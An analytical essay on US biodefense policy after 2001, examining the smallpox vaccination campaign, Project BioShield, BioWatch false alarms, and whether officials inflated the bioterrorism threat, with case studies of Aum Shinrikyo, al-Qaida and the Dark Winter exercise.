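The government announced the campaign on 13 December 2002. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) described vaccinating people against "a disease that does not exist" as an extraordinary decision. The plan was to vaccinate about half a million volunteer health workers first, so that they could safely treat patients and vaccinate others after an attack. Up to 10 million more health and emergency workers would follow, and the armed forces ran their own programme. According to Kadlec, the fear of smallpox came partly from intelligence suggesting that Iraq, Russia and North Korea held the virus for use as a weapon.

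By April 2003, the US had vaccinated 365,000 military personnel against smallpox but only 29,584 civilians, according to *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004). A later literature review, *Concerns over cardiovascular manifestations associated with monkeypox immunization*, puts the number of civilians at 37,901, less than 8% of the initial target.

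The vaccine contains a live virus related to smallpox, and doctors knew its dangers from decades of use. Of every million people vaccinated, one or two had died and 15 to 50 had suffered life-threatening complications. In 2003 doctors also saw inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it in about 21 civilians, or 55 of every 100,000 who took the vaccine. None died, but 43% were hospitalized. The vaccine was almost certainly the cause. *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis* cites a rate of 16.1 per 100,000 among service members vaccinated for the first time, against 2.16 among comparable unvaccinated ones.

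Seven heart attacks, three of them fatal, are harder to interpret because some people in a group of nearly 400,000 adults would have had heart attacks anyway. Thorpe and colleagues checked death certificates from 1947, when New York City vaccinated more than six million people during an outbreak, and found no increase in cardiac deaths.

These risks were small, but health workers had little to weigh them against. In January 2003, CDC director Julie Gerberding told reporters that a terrorist attack with smallpox was "possible" and that the campaign was about national defence as well as public health (PBS, 2003). The Institute of Medicine's committee had just warned that the timetable was too rushed. In the lessons chapter of its review, published by the National Academies, the committee listed the lack of an explicit scientific and public health rationale among its main findings.

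By a rough calculation, given smallpox's death rate of about three in ten, vaccination improved a worker's own chance of survival only if her chance of catching the disease was above about 1 in 200,000. Anyone who expected an attack soon would have put her risk well above that, but a worker could not tell from the word "possible" whether to expect one. She could also wait, because the vaccine still gives some protection if given within a few days of exposure. And until Congress created a compensation scheme in April 2003, she could not be sure that anyone would cover her costs if the vaccine harmed her.

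By that summer the committee was urging the CDC to pause and evaluate the programme before offering the vaccine to larger groups, according to a trade-press article, *IOM* (2003). The plan to vaccinate millions more never got going.

### Which benefits depended on the fear of an attack

BioShield has supported 29 projects and added 23 products to the national stockpile, and the FDA has licensed or approved 25 products, according to *Project Bioshield*, a summary from ASPR, the part of HHS that runs the programme. Hardly any company would have made these products for ordinary customers. But the count does not show how much good they have done, and most have had few opportunities to help.

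HHS ordered the smallpox vaccine from Bavarian Nordic in 2007 for people whose eczema or weak immune systems made the older vaccine too dangerous. When mpox spread in 2022 through many countries where it had been rare, US health officials offered the vaccine to people at risk. Doctors also prescribed the smallpox antiviral, though later trials found that it did not heal patients' sores any faster than a placebo.

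Without the fear of bioterrorism, the vaccine would probably not have been ready, because smallpox had been eradicated and mpox was rare outside Africa, so neither disease offered much of a market. The benefit was a lucky side effect. A fund of the same size for natural outbreaks might have paid for an mpox vaccine, but it might just as easily have focused on a different disease.

Other benefits could have been justified on public health grounds alone. BARDA spent about $100 million on general innovation, which helped produce a rapid diagnostic device and a portable ventilator. The BioShield Act also gave HHS the power to authorise unapproved products in an emergency. Officials used it for antivirals, masks and tests in the 2009 flu pandemic, and later for the first COVID-19 vaccines. Pandemics are reason enough for such a power, but Congress created it only when it was worried about bioterrorism.

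### Wrong threat, bad design or unused insurance

People who call this spending a waste may mean that the threat was misjudged, that officials designed the programme badly, or that the country bought insurance it turned out not to need. Evidence for one of these criticisms is often not evidence for the others.

The VaxGen contract was badly designed. It would have been a mistake even if al-Qaida had been close to building an anthrax weapon, because the vaccine was five to eight years from completion and could not have helped in time. Officials may have hurried because they overestimated the danger, but the contract's failure does not show that they did.

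The case for the smallpox vaccination campaign depended far more on the threat being real than the case for stockpiling did. Storing vaccine only costs money, while vaccinating people injures some of them whether or not an attack comes. The government also took the safer precaution of storing enough vaccine for the whole population. To justify vaccinating people in advance as well, officials needed to show that an attack was likely enough to outweigh the injuries vaccination was certain to cause, and they never publicly did.

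Kadlec defended BioShield as an "insurance policy", which can be worth buying even though most of the medicines have never been needed. But insurance can still cost too much. BioShield's purchases averaged $330 million a year. If saving a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that US agencies use, the medicines had to save an average of 33 lives a year to be worth their price. Medicines that would save 10,000 people in a large attack meet that standard if such an attack is expected more often than about once every 300 years. If they would save only 1,000 people, perhaps because the doses arrive late, the attack has to be expected more often than about once every 30 years.

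So whether the insurance was worth buying depends on how likely an attack was, and HHS began buying without even a relative estimate of that likelihood. It signed the VaxGen contract, the largest in BioShield's first decade, in 2004, two years before Homeland Security completed its first ranking of biological agents by risk.

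## BioWatch: detecting rare attacks and the problem of false alarms

The government built BioWatch, a network of air samplers, to warn officials of an attack before people fell ill. Many of the medicines in the stockpile work best when people take them after breathing in a pathogen but before they feel ill. The Senate staff who took antibiotics in October 2001 stayed well, but they knew they were at risk because an aide had opened a letter containing powder. Nobody would see a cloud of bacteria drifting through a city, and doctors might take days to recognise the first cases.

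President Bush announced the BioWatch network in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had samplers running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days and expanded to more than 30 in 2005.

### From filter to alarm

GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) describes a largely manual process. Each sampler draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. A technician then collects the filter and brings it to a public health laboratory, which can take four hours, and testing takes up to eight more. Bacteria may go undetected for 36 hours if they reach the filter at the start of the 24 hours, but for only about 12 if they reach it at the end.

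The laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction, a technique that copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. Staff first look for one stretch of DNA from each agent on BioWatch's list. If they find a match, they look for several other stretches from the same agent. If those match too, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", in effect an alarm.

An alarm means only that matching DNA was on the filter, not that the organism was alive, that anyone breathed it in, or that anyone released it on purpose. *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), a National Academies committee report, called the official term for an alarm misleading because an alarm alone would rarely give health officials enough reason to act.

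### What counts as a false alarm

*The biodefender that cries wolf* (Los Angeles Times, July 2012) reported that federal agencies had documented 56 false alarms through 2008. That same month Alexander Garza, the Department of Homeland Security's chief medical officer, said that "there has never been a false positive result". The Los Angeles Times (2012) contrasted his remark with internal documents, but the two sides were using different definitions of a false positive.

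The National Academies defined a laboratory false positive as a positive result when the target organism is not present, and a false alarm as an alarm when no attack has happened, even if the target organism was on the filter. The table applies these definitions to the possible causes of an alarm.

| Cause of the alarm | Laboratory false positive? | False alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination in the laboratory or a faulty test | Yes | Yes |
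| A harmless relative that shares the tested DNA | Disputed | Yes |
| The dangerous organism, present naturally | No | Yes |
| A deliberate release | No | No |

Garza compared BioWatch to a smoke detector, which goes off for burnt toast as well as for a house fire, according to CIDRAP News' *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012). In his view, detecting an organism that lives in the environment was not an error, and experts then had to decide what the detection meant. His comparison fits cases where the dangerous organism was present. Rabbits and squirrels, for example, carry tularemia, a sometimes fatal disease. A former official recalled on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, hearing one alarm explained as "somebody put another rabbit through a woodchipper".

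But according to experts, a harmless relative of the tularemia bacterium seems to have caused most of the alarms. The test correctly matched some DNA, but the organism it was supposed to find was not there. GAO counted 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, none of them linked to an attack or a threat to public health. CDC scientists called all 149 false positives.

Garza reported 37 detections in seven million tests. His count differs from GAO's partly because they cover different years. He may also have counted episodes, whereas GAO's definition counts each sampler separately, and a single episode in Houston in October 2003 involved three samplers.

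The critics had the better definition for judging a warning system. A health officer deciding whether to hand out antibiotics needs to know whether there has been an attack. It makes little difference to her whether a false alarm came from a laboratory mistake or from correctly detecting a bacterium that no one had released. The difference matters for fixing the system, because better laboratory practice prevents contamination, but only a more specific test can tell a dangerous bacterium from its relatives. No DNA test can tell whether a dangerous bacterium was released by a terrorist or came from an infected animal.

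### Why almost every alarm is false

False alarms would outnumber real ones even if the tests were very good, because attacks are so rare. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a network covers 30 cities every day of the year, or 10,950 city-days, and produces one false alarm per 1,000 city-days. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that someone attacks one of the cities, and that the network detects 80% of attacks.

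This network produces about 11 false alarms a year. It produces an average of 0.008 true alarms a year (0.01 × 0.8), or one every 125 years. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

0.008 ÷ (10.95 + 0.008) ≈ 0.0007

That is 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400.

The assumed number of false alarms is close to BioWatch's early record of 149 alarms in 12 years, or about 12 a year. The 1% chance of an attack is only an assumption, and the National Academies committee noted considerable uncertainty about the real likelihood. But even if the chance were 10% a year, more than 99% of alarms would still be false.

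Even if the network detected every attack, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only from 0.07% to 0.09%. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that chance to 0.7%. For an alarm to be as likely to be real as false, all 30 cities together could have only one false alarm every 125 years.

A system can be accurate on almost every test and still be wrong every time it raises an alarm. Garza reported one detection of a natural organism in about 190,000 BioWatch tests, which is an excellent rate for most purposes. But BioWatch runs a huge number of tests, and there had been no attacks for it to find, so every alarm was false. The same arithmetic applies to any warning of a rare event, including one from a person.

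The former official on The Volokh Conspiracy defended BioWatch by comparing it to the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which also gives many false positives. But prostate cancer is common among older men, so a fair share of positive PSA tests are correct, whereas BioWatch has never detected an attack.

An alarm is still useful. In the example, the chance of an attack on a particular city on a particular day is about 1 in 1.1 million, and an alarm makes it about 800 times higher. That is a good reason to call hospitals and take more samples, which does little harm if the alarm is false, but a poor reason to evacuate a stadium. The National Academies called these "low-regret" and "high-regret" decisions.

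### Waiting for confirmation

Further evidence can make an alarm much more convincing. Suppose officials in the example run a second test that always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms 1 in 100 false alarms. If it is also positive, the chance of an attack rises to about 7%. A positive result from a third, equally accurate test would raise it to about 88%.

This works only if the tests can go wrong for different reasons. A bacterium that triggers a false positive once will probably trigger another on the same test. During the Winter Olympics in February 2002, scientists running a prototype of BioWatch found signs of anthrax in a sample from Salt Lake City's airport. Utah's governor, Mike Leavitt, later told the Los Angeles Times that they had retested it four times and got a positive result each time. He held off closing the airport to wait for a final round of tests, which came back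 negative that evening. Nobody ever identified what had caused the positive results.

Colorado officials faced a similar decision on 28 August 2008, when a sampler at the Democratic National Convention in Denver tested positive for tularemia. Barack Obama was due to speak to 80,000 people that night. The officials considered evacuating the site, distributing antibiotics or moving the speech. But no other sampler run by the state had tested positive, and hospitals did not seem to have unusual cases. The state collected more samples, discreetly to avoid a panic. After six hours, officials decided the result was a false alarm.

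Waiting to confirm a BioWatch signal helps officials avoid false alarms, but the same caution would delay the response to a real attack. In September 2005, filters from the National Mall in Washington showed signs of the bacterium that causes tularemia after a weekend that drew tens of thousands of people. The results did not meet the full criteria for an alarm. Federal officials debated what to do for days, and local officials heard about it only four or five days after the event, from the CDC instead of Homeland Security, according to the National Academies. Nobody fell ill. If there had been an attack, many visitors would have gone home before anyone told them to see a doctor.

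By mid-2012 state and local officials had never ordered an evacuation or distributed medicines because of a BioWatch alarm. Several people who attended a White House meeting in November 2011 told the Los Angeles Times that CDC officials had said they would not rush medicines to a city until further sampling confirmed the alarm. Some local officials told the National Academies committee that they would probably wait for the first patients before acting. Waiting would defeat most of BioWatch's purpose, although doctors who knew about the alarm might recognise those patients sooner.

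In Houston in 2003, the city's health director, Mary desVignes-Kendrick, wanted to ask hospitals whether they had missed early cases of tularemia, but Homeland Security told her not to tell doctors and nurses what she was looking for.

David Persse, who later became Houston's public health authority, was more positive. He told CIDRAP News that if BioWatch detected an anthrax attack, the city would probably know three days before patients began arriving at emergency rooms, though he admitted he could not be sure it would detect one. His argument is reasonable, because even a day or two spent preparing clinics could save lives. But the benefit depends on officials starting to prepare while they still think the alarm is probably false.

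### A network nobody had properly tested

The government deployed BioWatch before knowing how well it worked. In February 2003 the JASON group, a panel of scientists who advise the Defense Department, concluded that a nationwide deployment of such sensors was "not realistic". The Pentagon had asked another group of scientists to measure how often dangerous bacteria appear in nature, which might have revealed the harmless relatives of the tularemia bacterium, but administration officials disbanded the group. Major General Stephen Reeves, who oversaw the deployment, told the Los Angeles Times that in senior discussions "the issue of efficacy really wasn't on the table". He thought the network was good public relations but not effective.

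Officials continued to reassure Congress. In February 2004, three weeks after health officials in Houston had dismissed an alarm near the Super Bowl stadium, Homeland Security's Charles McQueary told a House subcommittee that BioWatch had not yet had a false alarm. He later said he believed the samplers had found real tularemia bacteria. In 2007 his successor, Jay Cohen, called the programme "an enormous success story". These officials were exaggerating how well the defence worked, which is different from exaggerating the threat, though both make spending easier to justify.

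The National Academies committee found in 2011 that the rush to deploy BioWatch had left too little time for testing. The committee could not judge whether the system met its users' needs because the Department of Homeland Security had not collected some of the necessary data. GAO reached a similar conclusion in 2015. Officials said BioWatch could detect catastrophic attacks, but after 12 years they had not set the technical requirements needed to check that claim. They had run computer simulations and laboratory tests but had never combined the results into an overall assessment.

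Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable because testers can't release a deadly pathogen in a city to see whether the samplers find it. They have to use harmless substitutes or sealed chambers. But GAO thought the department could have done much more with the evidence it had. GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, is quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) as saying, "You can't claim it works." GAO's evidence supports that statement, but not the stronger claim that BioWatch does not work.

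The department did make progress on false alarms. In 2011 and 2012 it adopted a stricter standard for positive results and new tests that could better distinguish the tularemia bacterium from its relatives. The last of these changes came in December 2012, and BioWatch had no alarms from then until the end of 2014. GAO did not check whether the changes were the reason, and the number of alarms had varied a lot before. Still, by the time GAO published its audit, critics who said BioWatch constantly raised false alarms were partly describing an older version of the system.

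Fewer false alarms do not show that BioWatch would detect a real attack, because a detector that is switched off also gives no false alarms.

BioWatch cost about $87 million in fiscal 2015. Under the example's assumptions, it would detect one attack every 125 years, or one for about every $11 billion spent at that rate. To justify that cost at $10 million per life, the value used above for BioShield, each detection would have to save about 1,100 more people than doctors would have saved without BioWatch. That is possible in a very large attack, but only if the network works as well as the example assumes and officials act on the alarm quickly.

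### Two attempts to replace it

In 2003, Homeland Security began developing an automated system, Generation 3, to shorten the delay. It would collect air, test it and send the results without anyone handling a filter. Officials wanted results in under six hours. They expected to save on labour, but the Los Angeles Times reported that buying and running the new equipment would cost about $3.1 billion over five years.

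Faster testing does not in itself make alarms more believable. A machine that tests the air every four to six hours runs four to six tests a day, while the existing system usually runs one. If each test were equally likely to raise a false alarm, there would be four to six times as many. Persse was also worried because he expected the new machines to report only positive or negative, while the existing tests gave him a number he could compare with earlier results in Houston.

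The department tested candidate machines in 2010 and 2011 and ran into difficulties. In 2012, GAO urged it to reconsider whether it needed Generation 3 and to compare the alternatives. The department commissioned that comparison, concluded that the advantages did not justify the cost, and cancelled the program in April 2014. The decision was late but probably good, since the department would otherwise have spent billions replacing a system whose performance it could not measure.

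The next replacement was Biodefense in the 21st Century, or BD21. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that its backers planned a much larger network of sensors, with as many as 9,000 devices by 2025, that would alert local authorities sooner. It also reported that military use and tests at an Army facility had already revealed critical problems with the devices. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reported that the department later paused the project until it could assess what the technology could do. The department had again made ambitious plans for deployment before making that assessment.

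In March 2021 the department's inspector general published another critical audit of BioWatch. Auditors again questioned the programme's value, according to the reference site WordDisk's summary of Associated Press coverage.

### BioWatch in 2026

BioWatch has outlasted both of its planned replacements. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026* describes a network that still operates in more than 30 metropolitan areas and draws air through filters for 24 hours at a time. The notice, issued in April 2026, offered local agencies up to $10 million to collect filters and deliver them to laboratories from May to July. The money covers three months of field work in some of those areas, so it is a small part of the programme's cost.

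In the same notice, DHS justifies the programme by calling a bioterrorist attack "a constant threat". It cites a study that found 33 biological attacks worldwide from 1970 to 2019, 21 of them in the United States. But that figure covers biological attacks of any kind, and BioWatch monitors only for airborne releases. DHS also cites an estimate of what an attack would cost per 100,000 people exposed, which measures vulnerability rather than threat.

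The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which ran BioWatch, no longer exists. It had a budget of $409 million in fiscal 2025 and no budget of its own in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). Congress moved some of its work on detection and disease surveillance to the Office of the Secretary, with $57 million. Training went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and a civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had led the office. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thought some of these moves made sense but the work would lose influence within the department.

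This arrangement may change. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would fund BioWatch and re-establish the office inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, another part of the department, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*.

Defenders of BioWatch also say it helps local officials work together and plan for emergencies. Each area has a committee of health officials, emergency services and others that decides how to respond to an alarm. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the parent office from 2023 to 2025, wrote in The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* that Seattle officials had told her the city's public health and public safety leaders met regularly only through these committees. She said the Seattle group was the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States, and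 credited the working relationships it had built. Paul Biedrzycki of Milwaukee's health department told CIDRAP News that even the false alarms had helped officials find gaps in their plans and improve them.

Callahan's account is weak evidence that BioWatch helped the response to COVID-19, because she was arguing against the closure of her former office and repeating what local officials had told her. Relations with those officials were not always good, either. The National Academies committee heard that Homeland Security had at first been reluctant to tell local officials where the samplers in their cities were. But people who regularly plan for an emergency together plausibly work better together when one comes. A city could get that benefit by holding the meetings without the samplers, though Seattle's officials apparently had no regular meeting of this kind until BioWatch required one.

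## What it means to say the threat was inflated

BioShield and BioWatch were worth their cost only if an attack was likely enough, and the government funded both before estimating how likely one was. Critics also make the more serious charge that officials and experts inflated the threat, meaning that they claimed more than the evidence at the time supported. To prove this, a critic needs a dated statement about the threat and a record of what the speaker knew, or could easily have found out, on that date.

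A threat can be inflated without anyone lying, because an official who repeats an exaggerated estimate in good faith still misleads the public. Leitenberg went further and wrote that the danger had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated", a passage the Carnegie Endowment quoted with approval. To show that anyone exaggerated deliberately, he would need evidence that they knew the danger was smaller than they claimed, which is much harder to find than evidence of the exaggeration itself.

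### Overspending, worst cases and failed forecasts

People often call a threat "inflated" when they mean that the government overspent on it. A government can overspend even if officials judge the threat accurately, just as a town that knows its flood risk can overpay for a flood wall. Evidence of overspending comes from contracts and test results rather than from what officials said about terrorists.

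Worst-case planners deliberately imagine an extreme event. An engineer can design a bridge to survive a once-in-500-years storm without predicting one, but she would be inflating the threat if she told the town council that the storm was on its way. A critic has to look at what the planners told their audience about likelihood, and whether the audience mistook an assumption for a finding.

An honest forecast can also fail to come true. If an analyst correctly gives a 10% chance of an attack within ten years, no attack will come nine times out of ten. To prove that the analyst inflated the threat, a critic would have to show that the evidence at the time supported a much lower figure, or that the analyst kept overestimating threats over many forecasts. Calling an attack "inevitable" is harder to defend, because no evidence about terrorists could justify that much certainty.

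### Leitenberg's argument

In January 2005 William Frist, a doctor and the US Senate majority leader, told the World Economic Forum that the greatest existential threat in the world was biological, and that an attack was inevitable within ten years. Tara O'Toole called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet. Leitenberg replied to claims like these in a monograph that December. He argued from five premises: fewer states had biological weapons programmes, no state was known to have helped terrorists get such weapons, the most serious terrorist efforts had failed, official exercises assumed abilities no group had, and the government had committed its money with almost no analysis of the threat.

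On the first premise, US officials counted four state programmes in 1972, ten in 1989, 12 in 1997 and 13 in July 2001. By 2005 four countries had dropped off the list. South Africa had ended its programme by 1995, and Iraq had disbanded its programme between 1992 and 1995. British and American teams found at the end of 2003 that Libya had never had one, and in 2004 the US withdrew its accusation against Cuba. Leitenberg was right about the trend, but officials in 2001 would have had trouble seeing it because the official count was then at its highest. As late as November 2002, a senior US diplomat said that Libya had a programme.

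The second premise held in 2001 as well as in 2005. According to Leitenberg, US intelligence agencies had always thought it very unlikely that a state would give terrorists a biological weapon. That judgement rested only on an absence of evidence, and the Soviet Union and Iraq had hidden whole programmes for years. Still, some people made claims that went beyond the evidence. In June 2005 D. A. Henderson, an architect of US smallpox policy, told a seminar that former Soviet scientists had gone to North Korea, Iraq and Iran. US intelligence knew of none in North Korea or Iraq, and the ten or so who went to Iran came mostly from institutes outside the weapons programme.

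The evidence for the last premise was public before the anthrax letters. GAO reported in September 1999 that the government had never prepared a threat assessment of chemical and biological terrorism, meaning a study of particular groups, their abilities and their aims. Homeland Security finished its first attempt at one in January 2006. The assessment ranked 28 agents by multiplying the estimated likelihood of an attack by the expected harm, with extra weight for catastrophes. Many of the likelihood estimates relied on experts' subjective judgement. Leitenberg objected that this was still an assessment of vulnerability rather than threat, because there were few or no active terrorist programmes for intelligence agencies to report on.

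In the smallpox vaccination campaign, the committee that advises the government on vaccines received no assessment of the threat, according to Relias Media's *Is fear of airborne smallpox behind the federal government’s desire for more*. For the first time in its history, it recommended vaccination without knowing the risk of disease. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, said its members were "groping in the dark", though he thought their caution reasonable.

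The missing analysis shows only that officials did not know the size of the threat, so their alarm could have been too great or too small. To argue that it was too great, Leitenberg needed his other two premises, about what terrorists had tried and the assumptions behind the exercises.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had more money and time for biological weapons than any other terrorist group on record. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level. The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary and prominent advocate of stronger biodefense. The team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some on death row. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of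 the project, summarised the results in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, a powerful poison that certain bacteria produce. It brewed perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid and sprayed some of it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult tried to spread anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings, but it used a vaccine strain, which harmed nobody. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack two years later.

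Bleek concluded that the cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either microbe. He thought that even with one, the cult would have faced several other obstacles, any of which could have stopped it.

Aum's chemists did better than its biologists. They made the nerve agent sarin, which killed seven people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 in the Tokyo subway in 1995, where it also injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Danzig attributed the difference to tacit knowledge. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The cult became what Reader, in *Globally Aum* (2012), calls the "public face" of both chemical and biological terrorism, although it had succeeded only at chemical terrorism.

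For Leitenberg, Aum showed that a rich and determined group could work for years and fail. Danzig's team saw grounds for both comfort and concern. The cult failed as much through its own mistakes as through the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. It also kept trying after each failure, and the police did not notice its biological attacks. This is a serious reply to Leitenberg, but the team's own evidence shows that the cult was nowhere near a working biological weapon. At most, the case shows that another group might find some of the obstacles easier to overcome.

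Officials in 2001 knew that Aum had failed, but much of the detail was still new a decade later, according to CNAS (2011), the think tank that published a study of the cult. Without knowing why Aum had failed, officials had less reason to expect that the next group would fail too.

### Al-Qaida in Afghanistan

Al-Qaida got less far than Aum, but it had less time. In December 2001 US forces near Kandahar found some basic laboratory equipment, 11 books and 21 scientific papers, most of the papers decades old. They also found letters from a Pakistani microbiologist who had gathered literature and looked for cultures in Europe, but would not do the laboratory work himself. That job went to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in biology. According to Leitenberg, Sufaat never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax. Malaysian police arrested him in December 2001. An early budget for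 chemical and biological work had been $2,000 to $4,000, which Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, considered wasted.

Some officials described this effort as far more advanced. In February 2002 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, said that bin Laden was "pursuing a sophisticated biological weapons research program". A year later he told senators that bin Laden "has a sophisticated biological weapons capability". Leitenberg accepted that the first statement was arguably true, but nothing declassified since then supports the second. Between the two statements, General Tommy Franks reported that searches of more than 110 sites had found no evidence of a finished weapon.

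Those who took al-Qaida more seriously stressed its intent. The attacks of 11 September had shown that it wanted to kill thousands and could organise a complex plot. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction after 2001, argued in a 2010 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center that al-Qaida's leaders had sought such weapons seriously for years. He thought they passed over cruder weapons because they wanted mass casualties, so the lack of small attacks did not show a lack of interest. Al-Zawahiri had also learned from his early failure, and wrote in April 1999 that the fastest and cheapest way forward was to find a specialist.

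In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence judged that the programme had been more advanced than analysts thought before the war. It described two sites with commercial equipment and mentioned reports that the group had isolated a microbe, probably anthrax, which the commission called only "Agent X". The commission noted doubts about whether this information was reliable. According to Leitenberg, one of its members said that people should be as sceptical of the information as of the earlier claims about Iraq's biological weapons.

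By the end of 2001 there was strong evidence that al-Qaida wanted biological weapons but little that it could make them. The invasion of Afghanistan interrupted its programme before laboratory work had properly begun, so comparing its failure to Aum Shinrikyo's is misleading. Officials also had a fair reason to worry more when the programme was discovered, because US intelligence had largely missed it while it was under way.

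A clearer case of inflation came from London. In 2003 the police raided a flat in Wood Green and found 22 castor beans, the raw material of the poison ricin. A quick field test was positive for ricin, but within two days government scientists had established that there was none. A colleague then wrongly told the police that the scientists had found traces. In February 2005 a United Nations group still reported that people linked to al-Qaida in Britain had come close to an attack. The evidence against that claim had existed for about two years, but the error could have persisted without anyone lying.

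Loud warnings can also attract terrorists to the weapons they describe. Al-Zawahiri wrote in the same 1999 memo that al-Qaida had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Leitenberg thought al-Zawahiri was referring to a 1997 television appearance in which William Cohen, the US defense secretary, held up a bag of sugar to represent anthrax. But according to Bleek, Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided after his followers' repeated failures that American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

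### The letters as the hard case

The anthrax letters are the best evidence against Leitenberg, because someone acting without a government's orders made and used a deadly biological weapon. Leitenberg excluded whoever had sent the letters when he wrote that no terrorist group had the abilities that official scenarios assumed.

That is reasonable if the sender was Bruce Ivins, because no known terrorist group could match his training and access to the bacteria. Leitenberg (2009) argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* that the FBI's announcement naming him completely changed where the danger appeared to lie.

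The same facts can also support alarm. If Ivins was guilty, one person could carry out an anthrax attack without the backing of a state or an organisation. Intelligence agencies that watch terrorist groups would not have detected him. Al-Zawahiri had been looking for such a specialist, and a group that recruited one might avoid most of the obstacles that defeated Aum.

The two sides are estimating different things. Official warnings were usually about whether a group of outsiders could build a weapon from nothing, and the anthrax letters provide little evidence about that. They provide more evidence about whether anyone at all might carry out a biological attack, and they make one look more likely than it did before. Someone who accepts both points would worry less about terrorist camps and more about who works in laboratories, and would see the expansion of those laboratories as part of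 the problem.

Nobody could reason this way in October 2001, when the only clues to the sender's identity were a postmark and a few lines praising Allah. Anna Johnson-Winegar, a former senior Pentagon official for biological defense, said that without knowing the source or the motive, "we are unable to make intelligent assessments" of the chance of another attack. It was reasonable for officials to raise their estimate of the danger at that point. Once the FBI suspected an American laboratory, however, there was less reason to keep citing the letters as proof of what terrorists could do.

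### Dark Winter

The exercise that most shaped official thinking took place before the letters. On 22 and 23 June 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington, former senior officials acted out three National Security Council meetings during a fictional smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. O'Toole and her colleague Tom Inglesby were among the main designers. According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' own summary, the disease spread to 25 states and 15 other countries in 13 days.

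*Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett 2006) sets out the assumptions behind the scenario. Attackers infect 3,000 people in shopping malls in three cities. Each patient infects ten others, 30% of patients die, and the country has 12 million doses of vaccine. In their first briefing, the players were told the death rate and the size of the vaccine stock, but not how many people the attackers had infected. By the end, the vaccine had run out, and the players were told that cases would grow tenfold with each round of infection.

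The number of people each patient infects matters so much because every round of infection multiplies new cases by that number. This table starts from 3,000 infections in every case and assumes nothing slows the disease. The lowest figure is the historical average that critics cited, and the middle one is the highest published estimate in a later review.

| People infected by each patient | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
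|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 6.9 | 20,700 | 143,000 | 986,000 |
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

Dark Winter's assumed transmission rate produces 37 times as many new cases by the fourth round as the historical average would. J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They become contagious only when symptoms appear, and by then most feel too ill to leave their beds. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that doctors would not isolate them effectively. Leitenberg added that such a high rate meant the players would lose whatever they did.

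The designers based their figure on 34 outbreaks in Europe between 1958 and 1973, when travellers brought smallpox back to countries that had got rid of it. They argued that a patient in those outbreaks could infect 10 to 20 people, and that the disease had never struck a population as crowded, mobile and unvaccinated as that of modern America. They could point to some alarming cases. In 1970 a single patient with a cough infected 19 people in a German hospital, one of whom had only stepped into the lobby. (The exercise's script gives the number as 30.)

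The designers had a point about immunity, because many people in post-war Europe had been vaccinated. The average of three new infections per case in those outbreaks therefore probably understates how fast smallpox would spread today. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a systematic review of outbreaks in Europe and North America, also found an average of about three, but it cites estimates of 3.5 to 6 from nineteenth-century Europe and 6.9 from Nigeria in 1967. Dark Winter's figure of ten is higher than all of these.

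The review also warned against relying on any single number, because outbreaks differed so much. In Yugoslavia in 1972, one returning pilgrim started an epidemic of 174 cases, yet he infected none of the 37 people who shared his bus or the 21 in his household. Historians remember such outbreaks because they were unusually large, so estimates based on them tend to be high. Most of the published estimates came after June 2001, but the outbreaks were decades old and the designers could have consulted specialists like Lane.

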